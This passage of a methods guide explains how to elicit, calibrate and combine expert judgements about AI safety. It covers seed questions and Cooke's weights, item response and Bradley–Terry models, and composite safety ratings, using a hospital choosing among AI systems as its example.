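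More recent predictions show a similar pattern. In LEAP's survey of November and December 2025, the median expert expected the best AI model to score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. A reader of its report noted that earlier scores came from only 15 problems, where 33% means five correct answers, so some of the jump could be luck.

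In spring 2026, LEAP asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year. Task length was defined as the time a human expert would need. The median expert forecast was 3.4 hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Before the survey closed, METR, the organisation that makes these measurements, published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

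Another group did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the predictions of 421 people, most of whom said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, with the results a year later:

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
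| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Will OpenAI raise its risk level for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons from medium to high? | 30% chance | Yes |

Of these questions, the one about weapons is the closest to a judgement about safety. Many forecasters doubted that models would soon give non-experts meaningful help with such weapons. Yet three-quarters of this group thought very advanced AI had more than a 10% chance of causing something as bad as human extinction. People who worry a great deal about AI can still underestimate a particular danger.

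Median forecasts show whether a group guessed too low or too high, but an organiser needs each member's range to measure overconfidence. An expert who predicted 62% for Cybench, with a 90% range of 35% to 90%, knew that her estimate was very uncertain, and the result fell inside her range.

### Familiarity with safety research

Since stated confidence is a doubtful guide, a survey organiser might prefer to weight experts by what they know, which could change the result. In Field's survey, 15% of respondents who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

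About 23% of the sample belonged to the familiar group, so the overall share who agreed was 35%. Counting each familiar expert three times would reduce it to 29%. This would improve the estimate only if the familiar experts are right, which the survey could not test.

Instrumental convergence is the theory that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. People who said they knew this theory better also tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounted for only about 5% of the variation in their answers.

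*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* suggests that unfamiliarity may explain some of the scepticism about AI risk. But the influence could run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. The study's participants also read a short passage, usually a warning about AI or other technologies, and their views barely changed. Reading a few pages is a weak test of what years of reading might do, but the result doesn't support the idea that informing sceptics will change their minds.

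### Testing experts on questions with known answers

A seed question is one whose answer the organiser knows or will soon know, but the expert does not. If an expert's 90% ranges contain the truth on only four of ten seed questions, she is almost certainly overconfident. A well-calibrated expert would do that badly or worse only about once in 7,000 attempts.

Ten questions are too few to detect milder overconfidence. An expert whose 90% ranges are well calibrated has a 7% chance of seven hits or fewer, so in a panel of 25 such experts, one or two would probably score that low by chance. An overconfident expert whose ranges contain the truth only 70% of the time has a 15% chance of nine or ten hits. These figures assume that the questions are unrelated. Ten questions about the next model from one company might amount to little more than one test.

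Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft University of Technology, turned this idea into a way of weighting experts, which he set out in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991). Engineers and risk analysts have used his "classical model" for decades. It works as follows:

1. Each expert answers every seed question with three numbers. She thinks the truth has a 5% chance of being below the lowest, a 50% chance of being below the middle one and a 95% chance of being below the highest.
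2. The analyst counts where the true answers fell. For a well-calibrated expert, about 5% should be below the lowest number, 45% between the lowest and the middle, 45% between the middle and the highest, and 5% above the highest.
3. The calibration score is the approximate probability that a well-calibrated expert would stray at least this far from those shares by chance. The analyst calculates 2N × Σ s ln(s/p), where N is the number of questions, s is the actual share in each of the four groups and p is the expected share, and looks the result up in a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.
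4. The information score measures how concentrated the expert's answers are, compared with spreading the probability evenly over a range wide enough to cover all the experts' answers. Narrower ranges earn a higher score.
5. The expert's weight is the calibration score multiplied by the information score. Anyone whose calibration score is below a chosen cutoff gets no weight.
6. For each question of real interest, the analyst averages the experts' probability distributions using these weights.

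Here are three invented experts who each answered ten seed questions, with invented information scores and no cutoff:

| Expert | Truth below range | In lower part | In upper part | Above range | Calibration | Information | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0.68 | 1.0 | 81% |
| Ben | 0 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 0.00003 | 2.0 | under 0.01% |
| Chloe | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.3 | 19% |

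Ben's ranges were the narrowest, but they contained the true value only four times, and all his misses were in the same direction. Chloe's ranges always contained the true value, but they were so wide that they gave little information, so she gets much less weight than Ana. Calibration scores vary far more than information scores, so an expert can't make up for calibration as poor as Ben's by giving narrow ranges.

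### The dispute over Cooke's weights

Performance weights will look good on the seed questions used to calculate them. A fairer test is cross-validation, in which analysts calculate the weights from some of the seed questions and test the weighted panel on the rest. Robert Clemen did this in *Comment on Cooke's Classical Method* (2008), leaving out one question at a time. Performance weights beat equal weights in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be due to chance.

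Cooke objected that this procedure is biased against his method. Leaving out a question that an expert got badly wrong raises that expert's weight in the test on that same question. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*, used larger test sets, calculating weights from 80% of the seed questions and testing them on the remaining 20%, for every possible split. On a score that multiplies calibration by information, performance weights scored higher in 26 of 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the probability of a result at least that favorable would be about 0.001.

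In the same analysis, performance weights scored about 75% as high as equal weights for calibration on the new questions. They still scored higher overall because their answers were about twice as informative. An engineer who needs a usable estimate may accept that tradeoff, but a hospital worried about rare but severe failures may prefer wider ranges that are more likely to include the truth.

Weighting experts equally already brings much of the benefit of having a panel. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was more accurate than a typical individual's by roughly one standard deviation. Individual forecasters could not beat simple rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend. The hospital should score such rules on its seed questions too, since an expert who does no better than a trend line has not yet shown special skill.

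### Seed questions for AI safety

Unpublished test results make the best seed questions, because experts cannot look them up. The hospital could use several sources:

- **Its own trials:** In 10,000 trial tasks last month, how many times did System Y open a patient's record without permission?
- **Outside testers:** In 500 attempts to make System Z reveal a patient's name, how many succeeded? (The testers would hold back the result until the survey closed.)
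- **Developers:** What will System X's next version score on a named safety test, run with the same settings as before?
- **Incident records:** How many faults will hospitals report to the maker of System Y in the next three months?

Some questions in the survey of 2025 forecasts had problems because they depended on a developer. One was whether OpenAI would raise its risk level for persuasion, but the company dropped that category during the year, so the question never got an answer. Some respondents predicted low hacking scores because they expected companies to avoid publishing high ones, so their answers partly reflected their views on publicity. Epoch AI also notes that the organisers updated the reference scores several weeks after the survey opened, so some people started from older figures than others. Trials that the hospital runs itself avoid these problems, provided the hospital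 fixes the method before anyone answers.

It is much less certain whether skill on such questions carries over to judgements that no test can check. One reason to think it does is that an expert whose ranges are far too narrow when she knows someone will check them has no obvious reason to be more careful when nobody can. V-Dem's data also offer modest support. Marquardt and colleagues identified experts who had rated Sweden as undemocratic or North Korea as democratic, which is close to failing a seed question. On four of the six questions, these experts were less reliable than the others, though the differences were generally small.

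However, predicting test results and judging a company's conduct require different knowledge. A former employee who knows how managers treat the safety policy may have no idea what the next model will score. Cooke's weights could give her judgment almost no influence and shift her weight to someone who follows benchmarks closely. Epoch AI's forecasters were mostly good at predicting benchmarks but much worse at predicting revenue or the risk from weapons.

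In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risks. Accurate forecasters were about as worried as inaccurate ones, so their record gives no reason to favour either side. People sometimes take this as proof that forecasting skill doesn't carry over to long-term questions, but accurate forecasters may still make better long-term predictions, and nobody can check that yet.

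The hospital can therefore use performance weights with more confidence for questions that resemble the seed questions. Past counts of unauthorised actions are a good test for experts who will estimate future counts but a poor one for experts who will judge whether managers would delay a release, so equal weights are safer for that judgement. In either case, the hospital should publish the result with and without performance weights, so that readers can see whether the ranking depends on them.

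Seed questions can also expose shared errors. If 20 of 25 experts give ranges entirely below the true number of failures, giving more weight to the other five may help, provided they were right for good reasons. If all 25 ranges were too low, no set of weights can correct the panel's answer, and the hospital needs different experts or more trials of its own.

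## Combining the experts' answers into one estimate

The simplest way to combine many scores is to take their mean, but the mean can be misleading when experts skip some of the systems.

### How the mean can create a ranking

Suppose three experts score three systems on the hospital's scale from 0 to 4, where a higher score means a safer system:

| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
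| Rater 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Rater 2 (lenient) | 4 | – | 4 |
| Rater 3 (severe) | – | 2 | 2 |
| **Mean** | **3.5** | **2.5** | **3.0** |

The mean scores rank A as the safest system and B as the least safe, but no expert saw any difference between the systems. A comes first because the lenient rater scored it and the severe one didn't, and B comes last for the opposite reason. Using medians doesn't help, because here they equal the means (3.5, 2.5 and 3.0).

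A model with one value per system and one severity per rater gives a different answer:

score = system's value − rater's severity

If every system has a value of 3, and the severities are 0 for rater 1, −1 for rater 2 and 1 for rater 3, the model predicts all seven scores exactly. If rater 2 had instead given A a 4 and C a 2, no values and severities would have fit all the scores exactly, because rater 1 gave those two systems the same score.

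The model can only show how systems compare with one another. Adding 1 to every value and every severity leaves every prediction unchanged, so the figure of 3 depends on the convention that severities average zero. To set the absolute level, the hospital needs something with a known place on the scale, such as its anchoring vignettes.

The perfect fit also doesn't prove that the systems are equally safe. Their true values could be 3.4 for A, 2.6 for B and 3.0 for C. If rater 2 is lenient by 0.8, rater 3 is severe by 0.8 and all three experts round to the nearest whole level, they will give exactly the scores in the table. Whole-number scores can hide real differences, especially when there are only seven scores.

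Examiners use a more elaborate version of this model, the many-facet Rasch model, to allow for strict and lenient markers. It predicts the odds of a higher score instead of the score itself, and also allows for some questions being harder to score well on than others. *Rating the Raters* (2026) applies the model to ratings of hateful comments. It treats a poor fit as information about the questions, the raters or the concept, not as a reason to adjust the model. If the hospital's scores fitted the model badly, for example, its experts might be using different definitions of an unauthorised action.

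These models usually assume that a rater is equally severe towards everyone. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out that this may be unrealistic, and that raters may also change during a session or judge one case in light of the previous one. A single severity value cannot describe the researchers who rated Tencent much higher than their colleagues did, but Western companies only a little higher.

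### The item response model

V-Dem uses a more flexible model, called an ordinal item response model. Statisticians developed item response models for educational tests, to infer a pupil's ability from right and wrong answers. V-Dem infers a country's judicial independence, for example, from experts' scores, and the hospital could infer a system's safety in the same way.

The model describes how an expert arrives at a score. She forms an impression of the system, which equals its true value plus some error. She then compares her impression with her own thresholds, the points at which she would move from one level of the scale to the next, and reports the level it falls in. The probability that rater r gives level k is:

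P(r gives k) = Φ((τ(r,k) − z) / σ(r)) − Φ((τ(r,k−1) − z) / σ(r))

- **z** is the system's true value, on a continuous scale where most systems lie between about −2 and 2.
- **τ(r,k)** (tau) is the upper threshold of level k for rater r, and τ(r,k−1) is the lower one. The lowest level has no lower limit and the highest has no upper limit.
- **σ(r)** (sigma) is the typical size of rater r's errors. A small value means a reliable rater.
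- **Φ** (phi) is the cumulative normal distribution. Φ(x) is the probability that a random draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below x.

Suppose System X has a true value of 0.3. Dana's thresholds are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and her typical error is 0.5. Erik is just as reliable, but all his thresholds are one unit higher. Farah has Dana's thresholds but a typical error of 2. The formula gives these chances for each score:

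| Expert | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 0% | 5% | 60% | 34% | 1% |
| Erik | 5% | 60% | 34% | 1% | 0% |
| Farah | 18% | 16% | 20% | 19% | 27% |

Dana and Erik have the same view of System X's safety, but Erik usually scores it one level lower. A 2 from Erik therefore suggests a safer system than a 2 from Dana does. Farah's score is close to a random pick, so a good estimate should give it little weight.

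Thresholds can capture more than an expert's overall severity. One expert may give a 4 only to a system that has never had an incident but use the rest of the scale like everyone else, so only her top threshold is unusually high. Because thresholds differ, experts who give the same score may not agree. As Pemstein and colleagues note, five experts who all choose "mostly respected" for a country may have quite different levels of respect in mind.

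In practice the analyst knows only the scores and has to estimate the values, thresholds and errors together. V-Dem's software searches for combinations that would make the observed scores likely. For each question, it runs four separate searches of at least 10,000 steps and keeps 1,800 plausible combinations in all. The estimate is the median of z across these combinations, and the spread of z shows the uncertainty. Each of V-Dem's more than 200 questions can take several days of computing.

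The result for each case is in effect an average of the experts' impressions that gives more weight to the more reliable experts. V-Dem also calculates a starting estimate from confidence-weighted scores, and this gets about as much weight as one typical expert.

Experts' raw scores for freedom from political killings in the Netherlands vary so much that the 95% ranges around their means overlap for every period since 1900, including the Nazi occupation. Once the model accounts for differences in the experts' thresholds and reliability, the occupation scores clearly below the other periods.

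### Why the model pools the raters

An expert who has scored only two systems, both harshly, may be severe or may just have seen two bad systems. An analyst who estimates that expert's thresholds from those two scores alone will often mistake chance for severity. Assuming that all experts have the same thresholds avoids that mistake but ignores real differences. Partial pooling is a compromise. The analyst assumes that experts' thresholds differ but cluster around a common average, and moves each expert's estimates away from that average only as far as the expert's scores justify.

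A single rater's severity is the simplest example of this idea. Suppose severities typically vary by half a level, individual errors are typically one level, and other experts have already established the systems' values well. The weight on a rater's own record is then n / (n + 4), where n is the number of systems she has scored. If she has scored two systems an average of one level below their known values, her estimated severity is 0.33 of a level. After 16 systems with the same average gap, the estimate rises to 0.8.

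Under these assumptions, pooling gives estimates of 3.36 for A, 2.64 for B and 3.0 for C in the opening example. These are much closer to the plain means than to the perfect fit, because seven scores are weak evidence that two of the three raters are unusual. If severities typically varied by a whole level, the estimates would be 3.2, 2.8 and 3.0. With so little data, the estimates depend heavily on what the analyst assumes about raters, so the analyst should report estimates under several assumptions.

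V-Dem pools thresholds at two levels, assuming that each expert's thresholds lie near the average for experts on the same country and that these country averages lie near a world average. The hospital could group its experts by profession instead, so that the estimate for a security tester with few ratings would start from the average thresholds of other security testers. Pemstein and colleagues write that V-Dem chose how tightly to pool "after substantial experimentation", and they call the choice somewhat arbitrary.

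### Links between raters

A statistical model can compare raters only if shared systems link their scores. In the opening example, the analyst could do without rater 1 because raters 2 and 3 both scored C, which links rater 2's score for A to rater 3's score for B. But if rater 1 were dropped and rater 3 had not scored C, the analyst could not tell whether B is less safe than the other systems or rater 3 is a more severe rater.

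V-Dem has this problem on a large scale, because most of its experts rate only one country. To create links, it has some experts rate a second country over a long period, has others rate several countries for a single year, and asks nearly all of them to score the vignettes, which require no knowledge of any particular country. Pemstein and colleagues say the links are still too few to make countries fully comparable.

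A poorly linked case can get a badly wrong estimate. When V-Dem started every country from the same average value, the model pulled several northern European countries towards the middle of the scale, although their experts had given them perfect scores for decades. The estimate for the Netherlands fell in 2013–2014, the only period for which all its experts agreed that there were no political killings. V-Dem now starts each country from its experts' average score, which solves this problem but leaves any uncorrected leniency in the estimate.

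For AI, the hospital could ask every expert to rate one or two famous systems as well as the ones they know best. These shared ratings would link the experts on little-known products to everyone else. The links would be weaker if some experts judged the famous systems only by reputation.

Links over time matter as much, because panels change. V-Dem found that experts on the nineteenth century tend to give more generous scores than experts who rate the same countries from 1900 onward, probably because they compare each country with its harsher contemporaries. Both groups rated 1900–1920, so V-Dem can measure the difference. It also found that new experts who had rated only recent years might use different thresholds from those who had rated the whole century. New recruits now also score 1900, 1925, 1950, 1975 and 2000, and their scores for recent years have moved closer to those of longer-serving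 experts.

People who first judged AI systems in 2022 may have different standards from those who started in 2026. This is another reason for new AI Safety Index panels to regrade a few earlier files.

Assuming that a company's safety stays close to its previous level would be a risky way to get more data. V-Dem tried such a model, and it gave Germany a much better score for political killings during the Holocaust than any expert had intended, because the good scores after the war pulled the estimate up. A similar model for AI companies could hide a sudden collapse in safety, which is what a regulator would most want to know about.

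### Seven panellists and nine companies

The AI Safety Index has far too few grades for the full item response model. Its scale has 13 steps, from A+ to F, so the model must estimate 12 thresholds and one reliability for each panellist. If three panellists grade a domain, as they appear to have done for at least one domain in the previous edition, the model must estimate 39 numbers for the panellists and nine for the companies from only 27 grades. Even if all seven panellists graded the domain, it would have to estimate 100 numbers from 63 grades. Software could still produce an estimate under strong assumptions, but those assumptions would mostly determine the result.

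The model with one severity per rater can be fitted, since three panellists and nine companies require only 11 free parameters. But if each panellist grades all nine companies in a domain, as the institute's description suggests, the model gives exactly the same gaps between companies as the plain mean. It becomes useful when some panellists leave companies out.

A better use of so small a panel is to recalculate the scores without each panellist in turn. Outsiders can't do this, because the Future of Life Institute keeps individual grades confidential, but they can work out how unusual a panellist would have to be to determine the order of two companies. Suppose that three people grade each domain and that one of them covers three domains. If this panellist's view of the gap between two companies differs from the other graders' average by a full letter in all three, including the panellist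 changes the overall gap by about 0.17 points. The disagreement needed to explain the whole of each gap in the Future of Life Institute's latest scores is therefore:

| Companies | Gap in score | Disagreement needed, in letters |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | 0.38 | 2.3 |
| OpenAI and Google DeepMind | 0.27 | 1.6 |
| Google DeepMind and Meta | 0.69 | 4.1 |
| Meta and Z.ai | 0.44 | 2.6 |
| Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud | 0.01 | 0.1 |
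| Alibaba Cloud and xAI | 0.22 | 1.3 |
| xAI and DeepSeek | 0.18 | 1.1 |
| DeepSeek and Mistral | 0.14 | 0.8 |

A single panellist could hardly account for Google DeepMind's lead over Meta, because that person's grades for the two companies would have to differ by almost the whole grading scale. The order of the bottom five companies could easily depend on one panellist.

### What simulated experts reveal

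Without ground truth for real cases, researchers compare methods on simulated data. They choose the true values, generate scores from simulated experts with known faults, and see which method comes closest to those values.

Lindstädt, Proksch and Slapin (2018), in *When Experts Disagree*, argue for using the median. They gave 100 invented political parties positions between 0 and 10 and had 5, 10, 15 or 20 simulated experts rate them, with 1,000 runs for each panel size. Each expert's scale could be shifted or stretched, and each rating also contained random error. Adding experts made the mean more stable but no less biased, while the median recovered the true positions almost perfectly. The mode, the most common answer, did best with 15 experts.

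The mean fails in this simulation because errors near the ends of the scale mostly go in one direction. If the correct score is 4 out of 4, experts who misjudge the system can only score it too low. Five experts might give it 4, 4, 4, 3 and 1, which has a mean of 3.2 but a median of 4. At the bottom of the scale, errors can only raise the score. In the AI Safety Index, for example, two Fs and a D average 0.33, although the median is 0. Averaging may have helped companies such as Mistral, which got an F in five of its six domains. But the panellist who gave the D may also have noticed something that the others missed, and the median ignores that opinion.

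In a second version of the simulation, some experts placed certain extreme parties at the mirror-image position, such as 2 instead of 8. All three methods were biased in this version, the mean by far the most. Real experts have split similarly over France's National Front, which many placed at 2–3 or at 8–10 on economic policy, presumably because some of them counted its support for state intervention as left-wing. The mean put the party near the middle, where hardly any expert had placed it. Experts could split in the same way over a company that publishes its model weights, with some treating openness as a safeguard and others as a danger. The organiser should then report both groups' answers, because no single number represents the panel.

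The choice of method also affects real rankings. When Lindstädt and colleagues replaced the mean with the median or mode in a large survey of European parties, at least one pair of parties changed places in 20% to 50% of countries, depending on the year and the topic.

In *IRT Models for Expert-Coded Panel Data*, Marquardt and Pemstein (2018) recommended item response models instead. Each team had tested its preferred method on data that matched the method's assumptions. Marquardt and Pemstein (2021) therefore ran a broader comparison in *Estimating latent traits from expert surveys*. They copied the structure of V-Dem's data on political killings, with 1,445 experts and 26,120 combinations of country and year, and varied how the true values were distributed, how experts turned them into scores, and how much experts differed in their thresholds and reliability.

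The researchers tested four main methods, which were the item response model, Aldrich–McKelvey scaling, the bootstrapped mean and the bootstrapped median. Aldrich–McKelvey scaling assumes that each expert shifts and stretches the scale by a constant amount. For instance, an expert who shifts the scale by 1 and stretches it by half scores systems worth 0, 2 and 4 as 1, 2 and 3. The researchers ran the first two methods with and without partial pooling. Bootstrapping repeatedly draws a random sample from the experts' answers, allowing repeats, and recalculates the mean or median each time. The spread of the results shows the uncertainty.

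When experts differed little, the plain mean was about as accurate as the pooled models, but the models' uncertainty ranges contained the true values more often than the bootstrapped mean's range did. When experts differed a lot, both pooled models clearly beat the mean. Models without pooling never did better than pooled models, so pooling mattered more than the choice between thresholds and shifted scales.

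The median did worse than the mean in most conditions. It did slightly better only when the true values were spread evenly across the scale, experts differed little, and their scores followed the shift-and-stretch pattern. Those conditions resemble those in the simulation by Lindstädt and colleagues, in which many parties lay near the ends of the scale. The median is also crude when there are few experts and only five levels. For Turkey, the experts' mean score for freedom from political killings rises gradually between 1980 and 2001, while the median jumps once, in 1990.

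Marquardt and Pemstein helped to build V-Dem's model, so they were partly judging their own work. However, the pooled models assume that experts cluster by country, and Marquardt and Pemstein made the test harder for their method by generating experts who did not. They also expect the methods to differ less when more than five experts rate each case. The mean should therefore be good enough when similar experts all rate every system and few systems lie at the ends of the scale. The hospital would benefit from a pooled model if its experts came from different professions and each knew only some of the products.

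### Paired comparisons

Experts can say which of two AI systems is safer instead of scoring each one. A severe expert and a lenient one may both judge A safer than B, even if they would give each system different scores. Pemstein and colleagues expect experts to find such comparisons easier, because they may be able to rank cases they could not confidently score. V-Dem is investigating comparisons as a way to link countries and reduce its experts' workload.

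The standard way to turn comparisons into values is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A judged safer than B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b))

Here a and b are the values of the two systems, and exp is the exponential function. If the values are equal, the probability is 50%. The larger the difference between them, the closer the probability gets to 0% or 100%.

Suppose 24 experts compare three systems. Eighteen judge A safer than B, or odds of 3 to 1, and 16 judge B safer than C, or 2 to 1. The model multiplies these odds, so it predicts 6 to 1 for A over C, or about 21 of the 24 experts. If C's value is set at 0, B's is 0.69 and A's is 1.79. If only 12 experts actually preferred A to C, the model would fit badly. The experts might be thinking of data leaks when they compare A with B and of dangerous advice when they compare A with C. If so, the hospital should ask about each risk separately.

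Nine companies make 36 pairs and 20 make 190, so organisers usually give each expert only some of the pairs. The pairs must still link every company to every other, directly or through other companies, so that all the scores are on the same scale. If every expert prefers one company to all the others, the formula has no finite best estimate of that company's score, and analysts have to add an assumption that makes extreme scores less extreme.

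Comparing the systems only with each other cannot show whether any of them is safe enough, because the safest of three dangerous assistants would still rank first. The hospital could supply a standard by including its invented ward assistants in the comparisons. If, about half the time, experts judged System X safer than the invented assistant on the boundary between "occasionally" and "rarely", X would lie near that boundary too.

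### Discussion and second answers

The methods so far combine answers that experts gave independently, but others let the experts learn from one another first. In the Delphi method, which the 272-person study of AI risks used, organisers often repeat rounds of anonymous answers until the answers stop changing much.

The IDEA protocol has a single discussion and does not aim for agreement. Its name stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". For System X, it would work like this:

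1. Each expert privately estimates how many unauthorised actions the system would take in 10,000 tasks, giving a lowest, highest and best figure with reasons.
2. A facilitator shows the group all the estimates without names, and the experts discuss the evidence and what the question means.
3. Each expert privately gives new estimates.
4. The organiser averages the new estimates.

Discussion among the experts can improve the estimates in ways that averaging cannot, because experts can revise their answers based on what they learn. One expert may tell the others that the developer changed the system's permissions last month, and another may realize that she had been counting refusals.

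But people also move towards the group's answer just because others hold it. Suppose that 25 experts have individual errors of about 10 points and a shared error of 5, as in the earlier examples, and that after seeing the results each of them moves halfway to the group's mean. The mean stays the same, so it is no more accurate, but the spread of the answers halves. An analyst who calculates the uncertainty from that spread will report an error of 1 point instead of 2, although the actual error is still more than 5.

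Deference among experts can make their combined estimate worse. *Opinion Aggregation and Individual Expertise* (Martini and Sprenger, 2015) surveys mathematical models of group judgement, including some in which members revise their views according to how much they respect one another. As a simple case, suppose that three experts estimate 10, 20 and 60 unauthorised actions. The first two greatly respect the third, so in each round they move halfway to his answer, while he never moves. After one round the estimates are 35, 40 and 60, and after two they are 47.5, 50 and 60. The mean rises from 30 to 45 and then to 52.5, and it approaches 60 with further rounds. Following the third expert makes sense if he has seen the system's logs, but if he is only famous and the true number is 25, two rounds of deference have increased the error in the mean from 5 to 27.5.

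Hiding names helps, although experts may recognise a colleague's arguments. The hospital should also ask experts why they changed their answers, since "I had misread the question" is a better reason than "most people said 2". It should keep the answers from before and after discussion and score both sets on its seed questions, which would show whether discussion made this panel more accurate. If it fits an item response model, it should use the answers from before discussion, because the model assumes that experts' errors are independent and discussion makes those errors more alike.

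### Errors that all raters share

None of these methods can detect an error that all the raters share. In the opening example, suppose C's true value is 2, not 3, and everyone overrates it by one level because they all read the same misleading test report. The seven scores are the same as before, so the model still fits them perfectly with C at 3. Every score adds the shared error to the true value, so the scores can't be used to separate the two. Comparisons and discussion don't help either, because the experts will all rate C as safer than an equally safe system and confirm one another's reasons for doing so.

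Pemstein and colleagues acknowledge that V-Dem's model largely assumes experts have no systematic biases beyond differences in thresholds. A model that estimates reliability can even make a widely shared error worse. If nine experts rely on the misleading report and a tenth has tested C herself, her scores will differ from the others' in ways that look like random error. The model will then estimate that her reliability is low and give her less weight than a plain mean would. V-Dem's quality checks compare experts' newest scores with predictions based on their past scores and their colleagues' ratings, and a similar check would flag the tester as a possible problem. The hospital should ask an expert like her what she saw before it discounts her scores.

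## Turning several safety scores into one rating and showing its uncertainty

The hospital now has an estimate for each of its questions about each system, but it has to choose one system to buy. It can combine each system's estimates into a single number, which statisticians call a composite indicator. The standard guide to building one is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), which the OECD wrote with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The handbook deals with rankings of countries, but most of its ten steps apply just as well to AI products.

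The handbook also describes a long-running dispute over whether to combine scores at all. Some statisticians would report only the separate scores because they consider any weighting arbitrary. Others reply that a single number gets the attention of people who would never read a table. A hospital comparing two products can probably manage with the table, but a public rating of 20 products will need some kind of summary.

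### Putting the dimensions on one scale

The hospital rates dangerous advice, leaks of patient data, unauthorised actions and unhelpful refusals on its scale from 0 to 4. It also wants the overall rating to include the number of days each developer takes to fix a reported fault.

Min–max scaling is a common way to convert such a measure. It gives the best system a score of 1, the worst 0 and the others proportional scores in between. Suppose four developers take 2, 4, 5 and 60 days. Their scores are 1, 0.97, 0.95 and 0, so one very slow developer makes the other three look almost identical. If that developer leaves the market, the remaining scores become 1, 0.33 and 0, and the developer that takes four days loses about two-thirds of its score without changing anything.

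Ranking the developers from first to fourth avoids the distortion but treats a one-day gap the same as a 55-day gap. Fixed reference points, chosen before anyone sees the data, work better for safety ratings. The hospital could give a 4 for repairs within a day and a 0 for repairs that take more than a month, so a developer's score would depend only on its own record.

### Choosing the weights

According to the OECD handbook, weights are value judgements whatever method produces them. Equal weights are also a judgement, and may only mean that nobody knew enough to choose others. In an average, weights also set the trade-offs between dimensions. If dangerous advice has twice the weight of refusals, the hospital is agreeing to accept one level more of dangerous advice in return for two levels fewer refusals. People who are asked how "important" each dimension is may not realise that they are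 setting these trade-offs.

One way to set weights is to give clinicians, nurses and security staff 100 points each to divide among the dimensions. According to the handbook, this method suits at most 10 to 12 indicators, because longer lists overtax people. The handbook also warns against giving more weight to the indicators with the best data. For AI, for example, that would favour benchmark results over the treatment of whistleblowers simply because those results are easier to collect.

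When two dimensions overlap, the same incident can affect the combined rating twice. If an AI assistant opens the wrong patient's record and shows it to a nurse, the hospital may record both an unauthorised action and a leak. A high correlation between two dimensions is a reason to check for double counting, but it doesn't prove that one of them is redundant, since careful developers may do well on both.

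### When a strength may offset a weakness

Suppose system X scores 4, 4, 4 and 1 on the four kinds of failure, while system Y scores 3 on all of them. Which system rates as safer depends on how the hospital combines the scores. The arithmetic mean adds them and divides by four. The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the fourth root, which penalises uneven scores. The minimum keeps only the worst score.

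| Rule | X | Y | Y leads if the weight on X's weak dimension is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 3.25 | 3.0 | above 33% |
| Geometric mean | 2.83 | 3.0 | above 21% |
| Minimum | 1 | 3 | anything above zero |

The choice of rule also affects which improvements raise the rating most. If X's developer raises the 1 to a 2, the arithmetic mean rises by 0.25, the same as for a one-level gain on any other score. The geometric mean rises by 0.54, so a company that wants a better rating has more reason to work on its worst problem.

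However, the geometric mean depends on how the levels are numbered. If the hospital numbered them from 2 to 6 instead of 0 to 4, X would have 6, 6, 6 and 3, and its geometric mean would be 5.05 against 5 for Y. X would now lead, although neither system had changed. A single zero also makes the whole geometric mean 0. Six of the nine companies in the Summer 2026 AI Safety Index have an F in at least one domain, so all six would have a geometric mean of 0 if every F counted as 0.

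A better way to decide is to compare the failure rates that the levels stand for. Typical rates are 1 in 300 tasks for level 1, 1 in 30,000 for level 3 and 1 in 300,000 for level 4. In 300,000 tasks, X would then fail about 1,003 times (1,000 times on its weak dimension and once on each of the others), and Y would fail about 40 times. If all four kinds of failure are equally serious, X is about 25 times worse than Y, and ranking them by the arithmetic mean of their levels puts them in the wrong order.

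But the failures are not equally serious. If X's weakness is unhelpful refusals, and a refusal does a hundredth as much harm as the other failures, then X's total is equivalent to about 13 serious failures and Y's to about 30. This makes X the safer choice, although the scores haven't changed. A strength can therefore offset a weakness when both count toward the same total harm and the hospital is willing to say how much of one equals how much of the other.

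A strong safeguard can also make up for a weak one when both protect against the same harm. A model that users can easily persuade to give harmful answers may be acceptable if a filter catches nearly all of those answers.

Letting high scores offset low ones is much harder to defend when an attacker can choose how to attack. A thief who wants patient records will use the weakest defence, however good the others are, so the natural rule is to take the lowest score as the overall rating. Good scores elsewhere also should not make up for a failure that is irreversible or illegal.

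The minimum has its own drawbacks. It ignores every score but the lowest, so a system with four 1s ties with X. Random errors in the scores also tend to pull it below the true level. If a system's true level is 3 on all four dimensions and each score has a typical error of half a level, the lowest of the four scores will average about 2.5.

A sensible compromise for most buyers is to set a minimum safety score for each severe harm, reject any system that scores below any of these minimums, and compare the rest by estimated total harm, or by a weighted mean of their scores if total harm can't be estimated. The minimums are also value judgements, but everyone can see them.

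### Letting the reader choose

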